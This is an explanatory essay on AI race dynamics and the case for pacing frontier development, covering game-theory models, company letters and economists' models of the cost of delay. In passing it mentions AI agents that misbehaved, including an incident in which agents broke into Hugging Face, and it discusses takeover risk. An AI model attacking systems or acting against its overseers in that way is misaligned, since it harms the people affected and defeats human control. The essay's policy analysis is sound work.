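| Moving development into a secret government project | Theft by criminals and rivals | A hidden seizure of power, or an attack by a frightened rival |

Wide access to AI models already does visible harm. The NCSC lists cheap open models among the reasons for the rise in cyberattacks. Hardware also limits the benefit of wide access, because a citizen running one copy of a model cannot compete with a government running a million. Open models are more useful to companies, universities and smaller states with their own data centres, which can use them to prevent a monopoly.

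The right level of access probably differs by capability. Wide access makes sense for finding software flaws if defenders can repair them quickly. It makes much less sense for detailed help with pathogens, because one successful attack could kill a great many people before anyone had a vaccine.

Companies can also keep weights secret without hiding everything else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they are using them, and to share powerful capabilities among several groups that can check one another. This would only reduce the conflict, because some of the facts the public needs would also help competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

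## Competition between companies and between countries

If a company slows down to do more safety work and its competitors carry on at full speed, it loses customers and investors, and a competitor builds the dangerous model anyway. Companies and countries can therefore race each other even when all of them would prefer a slower pace.

### Why two cautious companies race

Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to slow down or race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the following payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* to set out the usual case for an arms race between countries. The payoffs apply equally well to two companies. Higher numbers are better.

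| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

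Slowing down alone is unattractive to a company partly because of how it earns back the cost of training. In a passage from June that Willison (2026) quotes, Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, explained that a company recoups much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts five months, a company that releases its model a month late loses a fifth of that time, unless its competitors are a month late too.

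A government can change the payoffs by fining companies that race. With a fine worth 1.5 points, racing while the other company slows brings 2.5 points, less than the 3 each company gets when both slow, so once both have slowed, neither gains by racing. But a company that expects its competitor to race will still race, because it gets 0.5 points by racing and 0 by slowing. A fine of more than 2 points makes slowing the better choice whatever the other company does.

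Inspection can also make slowing stable, even without a fine. If A sees that B has started to race, A will race as well, and B ends up with 2 instead of 4. If A has a probability *q* of noticing in time, B can expect 4 − 2*q* from racing, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is above one half. Inspectors who catch a little over half of all cheating could therefore hold an agreement together, as long as each company would really speed up again on hearing that the other had cheated. (Only the order of the numbers in the original table has any real meaning, so these thresholds are illustrations.)

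### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends the problem to any number of teams. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

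Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

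se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*), and falls as capability matters more relative to cutting corners (μ). It equals 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
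| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and everyone's capability is public, a leader half a point ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.5. Enmity also matters a great deal, and halving it for five teams cuts the three risks to 20%, 44% and 45%.

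However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that nobody can make or enforce an agreement.

In the model, the harm comes from rivals knowing how close they are to each other. This complicates the case for companies disclosing more, but an outside evaluator could confirm that a company is taking precautions without telling its competitors how capable its models are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that those who are behind in a race are a particular danger.

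*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of which were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of these programmes could afford to train a frontier model. But even a handful of careful companies will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may then decide the outcome for everyone.

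### How the companies came to ask for help

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition was pressuring every company and country not to slow down alone. Their one request was that Washington back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" when AI does much of the research, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

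More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. The signatories listed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Musk's xAI was notably absent. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the average employee thinks, but a large share of the best-known researchers signed it.

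Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, which may be one reason the wording is so mild. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as widely as experts disagree about AI, the bridge would be closed immediately. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would be any use against a self-improving superintelligence.

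In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to the general public and describes a sudden surge of outrage, including in Congress. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" a few days later, on 12 September. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Amodei proposed three steps:

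1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company would take them in to check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
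3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to reach, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement much harder.

The other leaders responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at lunchtime and Hassabis that evening, though Hassabis added that the details needed working out. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. He had also decided against selling shares to the public that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

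None of them had agreed on what pacing would involve. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that it could mean limits on what models can do, on the computing power used for research, or on how a company divides its resources between selling current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because a company could keep to one of these limits and still race. Leicht adds that the agreement would reduce risk only slightly if even one major developer stayed out.

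### Objections to the companies' request

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he objected to what they wanted in return. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do.

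Sacks is right that companies can take several useful steps without anyone's permission. Anthropic invited evaluators in, OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But a company that slows down while its rivals don't still gets the worst outcome for itself. Sacks suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, but that kind of agreement could get them into trouble under antitrust law.

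Product liability works like the fine in the two-company example, since it makes recklessness more expensive. It should work well for ordinary harm. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so victims will not have to prove that the developer was negligent. Liability is much weaker against catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that does $10 trillion of damage can compensate its victims for at most a tenth of their losses, so it has less reason to prevent the damage.

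Antitrust law is a real obstacle to companies slowing down together, though nobody knows how large. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like one. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may also deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this plainly benefits the public. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

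Companies that agreed with each other to slow down might break antitrust law even if their aim was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

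Critics suspect that the companies want such a law because they could shape it to protect themselves instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for measures that would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. It objects particularly to his proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, which it sees as a way to restrict open models.

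Amodei had answered this charge in August, saying that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what is in it (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself. According to Willison, Anthropic also says it has never advocated banning open-weight models.

Which companies benefit from a rule depends on its details. A safety test that costs $20 million adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $20 million one, so requiring the test of every developer would favour the largest companies. Exempting small training runs would fix that. A limit on the rate of progress is harder to judge, because it would restrict the leaders most but also make them harder to overtake. Open models are the most difficult case, because any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model will hurt open developers,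 whatever the motives behind the rule.

The companies' self-interest is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules themselves. But it does little to discredit the case for slowing down, because MIRI, which has no AI model to sell, wants far stricter limits than Amodei does.

### Could the US slow down and stay ahead of China?

The strongest objection is that a government can restrain its own companies but not those of other countries. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This limit is serious because Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, while most estimates put the American lead in research at months. Beijing also dismissed the September appeals as fearmongering.

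In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers pacing, by which he means that companies would limit the computing power they use for research but go on selling and using the models they already have. He assumes that pacing has safety benefits and asks only whether the US could do it without losing its lead over China. He argues that months of research are the wrong measure of that lead. He thinks the main American advantage is in AI computing power, where the US has about nine times as much as China, a gap that would take China years to close.

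The first of the argument's two parts concerns research speed. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, but Parrack estimates that it does research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This amounts to assuming that λ, the exponent for research effort in the growth equation for AI research, is about 0.5, since 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5.

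On that assumption, the American company could match its rival's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its computing power and spend the rest on safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much computing power as its rival, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead, with 43% of its computing power left over.

The second part is that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every attacker. If China had one unit of computing power and the US had nine, and each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left, 17 times China's 0.5. If four competing American companies each used half a unit for research, the US would still have 14 times as much left as China.

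Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow American companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of those delays. That is plausible, but OpenAI had several warnings before July and missed them for reasons that more time alone would not have fixed.

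Other estimates of the gap in computing power are broadly similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the total at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at 10 to 1 in late 2025 and equated it to a lead of one to two years. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China cannot easily catch up by making its own chips because the most advanced ones require a machine that only the Dutch company ASML has built. Smuggled chips could still narrow the gap if the US enforces its export controls badly.

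Parrack acknowledges that the weakest point in his analysis is theft, which could wipe out a lead of any size. Chinese companies can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which requires no break-in. Parrack counts this in favour of pacing because companies need time to improve their security, but extra time helps only if they use it for that.

The calculation of research speed also assumes that the two sides' models are equally capable. If China's became much better, each Chinese chip would do more research and the American advantage would shrink. China could also pool its companies' chips in a single project while American companies went on competing with each other. And running more copies of a weaker model does not always make up for its lower capability. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's hardest test network and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, so nine copies of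 Sol might accomplish less than one copy of Astra. The US could tolerate losing some of its lead, but falling a whole generation behind would be a real risk.

The measures that protect the American lead may also worsen the rivalry with China. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the US is most likely to reach an understanding with China on safety if it tightens export controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. That may be right, since a government has more reason to negotiate when it cannot win. But the controls also increase hostility, and in a model by Armstrong and colleagues, more hostility between teams leads every team to take fewer precautions.

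### Whether this is an arms race at all

Grace doubts that the prisoner's dilemma is the right game. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a little and the only side that builds them takes everything the other has. Powerful AI might instead destroy both sides, whoever builds it. In her example, building costs 1 point, a side that builds alone takes 10 points from the other, and there is a 50% chance that any building at all causes a disaster in which both sides lose 10. The average results are:

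| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −10, B gets −1 |
| A builds | A gets −1, B gets −10 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

Now each side does best by copying the other. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building, so it holds back too. If B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back, so it builds. Mutual restraint is stable without any fine or treaty, as long as each side believes the other will hold back.

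The result depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. Building alone brings 9 − 20*p* points on average, which is positive when *p* is below 45%, and the game is then an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, nobody would want to build under any circumstances. Grace says she invented her numbers, and the lower threshold depends heavily on the loss from a disaster. If that loss is 100 points instead of 10, restraint becomes stable once *p* exceeds about 8%.

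Two governments can therefore have different incentives to race if they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A government that shared Christiano's view that a takeover is "something like a coin flip" would have little reason to race against a cautious rival, while one that shared Amodei's belief that good engineering can make the risk very small would have a strong reason to race. Evidence of the danger could partly substitute for a treaty by discouraging both governments from racing, as long as both believed it.

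Grace also gives an example in which a side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing. Half of the benefit of any safety research reaches the rival in this example, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than trying to beat it. The argument fails if the rival ignores the research or if the company that produced the results keeps them to itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could be justified if the other side were certain to race, but that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. China's intentions are uncertain. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI throughout industry and public services. If so, the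 US has had little Chinese competition in the race to AGI. But a government can change its goals much faster than it can build data centres, so a strategy for restraint should not depend on China staying uninterested in AGI.

### Rivals who copy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, argues that slowing AI development in the United States also slows rivals who copy American models, because China cannot steal or distil a model that no American company has built. Suppose American companies advance by 12 points a year, and Chinese companies keep up by copying but would advance by only 6 on their own. If the Americans slow to 8, the Chinese will also slow to about 8 once they have copied the existing advances. If the Americans slow to 4, Chinese companies will eventually pass them through their own research.

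The US could therefore slow down considerably without losing first place, as long as it still moved faster than its rivals could on their own. If Parrack's figure of 1.9 is right, a Chinese company with equally good models would do research at about 53% of the full American speed, so American companies could slow down by almost half. They could slow down less if China pooled its chips or smuggled in more.

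## Economists' arguments about the cost of delay

A slowdown would make people wait longer for higher incomes and better medicine, even in a country with no rivals. Several economists have tried to weigh that loss against the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into their models, so the models can't settle the question, but they help identify which assumptions the answer depends on.

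### Trading income against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can run a powerful AI system for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises incomes by 10%, about five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. After 40 years, incomes have grown about 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 54.6), and the chance of extinction along the way is 33% (1 − e^(−0.4)).

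Whether the growth justifies the risk depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the US at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings growth worth 10% of income and a 1% risk of losing something worth six times income, which is an expected loss of 6% of income. The gain is larger, so society should continue. But life becomes more valuable relative to income as people get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual income. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so society should never begin.

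How soon the value of life reaches ten times income depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1% annual risk, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Incomes multiply by | Total risk of extinction |
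|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, money can raise well-being only up to a limit, and by Jones's figures an average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to what that person stands to lose by dying. Poorer people are further from the limit, so they would rationally accept more risk.

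Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks, so the 33% figure is not a recommendation. He also finds the γ = 1 case unappealing, because it implies that infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Most of the research he draws on uses higher values of γ, at which his model justifies very little risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

That caution largely disappears if AI also helps people live longer. In a second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. In the "longer lives" case, AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

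| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does, so they can offset a risk of death directly. With γ at 2 and infinite income, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also doubles lifespans, since every later generation would benefit.

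These high figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A society that waits ten years for safer AI loses ten years of the benefits and keeps the rest. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), who extended Jones's model, published a correction in August 2025 after finding that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

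His figures also support spending heavily on safety. He values an American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

### Waiting to learn whether a technology is safe

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT are more concerned that people may be unable to give up a technology after discovering its harms. Schools, for example, might be unable to withdraw chatbots that turned out to damage learning. In the model in their 2024 paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back and suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power.

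Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and the average wait for one that is coming is 20 years. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet years lower that chance to about 8%, and 40 lower it to about 3%. The example also assumes that if disaster struck, half the sectors would be unable to stop using the technology and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years and that all should have adopted it by about year 40. If AI raises growth to 3.8%, the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60.

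A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if its possible damage exceeds its benefits. Faster improvement increases the damage the technology does if it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little of their total value. Where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

Companies in this model adopt AI too quickly because they suffer only part of the harm. A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of AI according to the harm it might do to others. If that required too much information, the government could let low-risk sectors use AI freely and make the most dangerous ones wait. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand, though catastrophes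 that would bankrupt the company responsible are an obvious exception.

The main weakness of Acemoglu and Lensman's case is the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. But OpenAI learned what its agents would do by running them. If people learn best by using the technology, they will learn little from a long wait, and trials in a few low-risk sectors make more sense. The economic model is also about adoption, so it is a good argument for keeping AI out of power grids for now, but a much weaker one for training new models more slowly.

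### Whether faster growth could be safer

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that concern for humanity's survival should usually lead people to favour faster progress. They start with dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts ten years and the total risk is 9.5%. Stopping progress altogether would not avoid the danger, because even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over 1,000 years.

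Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. The argument is that existential risk would follow a similar path, provided governments respond sensibly, and that faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology, as when a company trains an AI system without knowing what it will do. Doubling the speed of development halves the number of years at risk. The total risk therefore stays the same if the annual risk doubles, but it doubles if the annual risk quadruples.

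Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves with time, regardless of how advanced technology is. In that example, speeding up technology makes a catastrophe that people might have avoided certain. This is close to what critics of the AI companies fear, and it would apply to AI if safety research could not speed up along with the models.

The January 2025 slides list three conditions for preferring faster AI development: AI must speed up technology across the board, the danger must not rise much faster than the speed of progress, and policymakers must balance safety and consumption well. The third looks doubtful when companies say that competition prevents them from slowing down. The slides add that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

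The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but pacing also allows a positive rate of progress. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the world may be at a low level of risk now, with a high peak ahead, in which case a temporary delay could easily be worthwhile. Twenty more years at an annual risk of 0.1% would add about 2 percentage points to the total risk, which would be worthwhile if the delay cut the risk at the peak from 20% to 15%.

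### Counting the deaths that delay would fail to prevent

Delaying AGI deployment is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year of waiting adds. Binder (2021) applied this rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. He also noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept much more risk, because they face a high risk of dying from other causes while they wait.

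The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make existential risk an academic subject, considers the timing of superintelligence from the viewpoint of people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left to live, which would rise to about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. By this measure, any risk below about 97% would be acceptable.

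That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. By his formula, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%.

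The answer depends heavily on whose survival counts. The last row of the table applies Binder's rule to humanity as a whole and assumes, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction until superintelligence arrives.

| What counts | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
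| The same, valuing each later year 3% less | 15% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

Even people now alive have conflicting interests. By the same formula, someone who expects to live another eight years should favour launching at a 54% risk of killing everyone, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would further shorten the best delay.

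The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this calculation assumes preferences few people have. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that living people also care whether their children have happy lives and whether the world ends, which a count of life-years leaves out. Another commenter points out that a launch could go wrong in ways worse than death, such as if a few people gained permanent power over everyone else.

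Bostrom replied there that he does not claim this viewpoint is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and argues that in practice governments care far more about present citizens than about people in the distant future. That may be true, but governments that neglect distant generations don't usually consider human extinction acceptable in exchange for longer lives.

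The result also depends on superintelligence bringing about a medical revolution. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom agrees that people could wait much longer for superintelligence if ordinary research or weaker AI produced effective anti-ageing treatments.

Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in some trials. Cutting a year from that process could make up for a year's delay in developing the AI that discovers the drugs. Companies could also keep using existing models for medical research during a slowdown, so patients would lose only the extra benefit of better models. A year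 of delay would lead to 62 million more deaths only if superintelligence prevented almost every death as soon as it arrived.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. An early pause might achieve little and make people less willing to pause later. When he published his paper, his advice was mainly an argument against slowing down. Now that the best models are close to AGI, it could support a slowdown fairly soon.

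### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI's benefits or dangers will arrive so suddenly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can kill. They want governments to make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic restrictions on who may build AI.

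If they are right, the cost of delay is also small. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around today's models loses little if the next model arrives a year late. Their argument therefore weakens the economic case for haste and the case for restraint about equally.

The events of 2026 suggest that some dangers spread much faster than the benefits. A criminal can use a new model without redesigning a factory or persuading a regulator, and a model can do harm even before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. AI companies also adopt their own models quickly, so AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Amodei worries that regulation and slow institutions will hold back the benefits of AI while its risks grow.

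Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives the best-known low estimate of AI's benefits. He forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.71% over ten years, and a later version of the paper lowered this to 0.66%. He estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work within the decade, and that it would lower the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.66%. *AI risk in race* contrasts the 0.71% forecast with much larger ones from Epoch AI and the AI companies.

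The method is sensible, but the inputs are based on 2023 technology. If AI could profitably do 20% of the work and cut the cost of that work by 30%, the same multiplication would give 6%, about nine times as much. The estimate also leaves out any acceleration of science, from which Amodei and Bostrom expect most of the benefit.

Measurements since then have been mixed. In a METR trial published in July 2025, AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. OpenAI's later survey of its researchers implies a substantial gain, but Epoch AI found that the best models' office work still fell short. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low for programming, but nobody has shown that it is too low for the whole economy.

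### What investors expect

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who warn of disaster to invest based on their forecasts. The argument is that they should be able to profit if they know something the market doesn't, and that if they won't bet, they may not really believe their forecasts.

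Extinction is an unusual thing to bet on because nobody would be alive to collect. Someone who expects it can gain only by spending money sooner, for example by borrowing now and repaying later. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this in 2023 to look for signs of such expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore push interest rates up. In a standard model,

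real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth rate

If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth is 10% and the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the rate is 12%. Long-term real rates in the US were below 2% when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon.

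This is good evidence that investors were not close to certain of such a future, but weak evidence about smaller probabilities. If investors thought the 12% world had a 10% chance and the 3% world a 90% chance, a 30-year bond in this model would yield about 3.3%. Government borrowing or a change in inflation could easily hide that 0.3-point difference. At even odds the yield would be about 5.1%, which would be much easier to notice. Low rates are therefore evidence against the claim that informed investors are nearly certain of imminent upheaval, but they don't weaken the case for a government to insure against a one-in-ten risk.

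Markets can also be slow to recognise a change. The politics and economics writer Matthew Yglesias replies to Cowen that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. Some of them recommend options that pay out if the stock market rises sharply. They expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this carries a real chance of extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. The opposite bet is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their investments look so much like the optimists'. Cowen's test can therefore show whether someone expects powerful AI, but not whether they are right about the danger.

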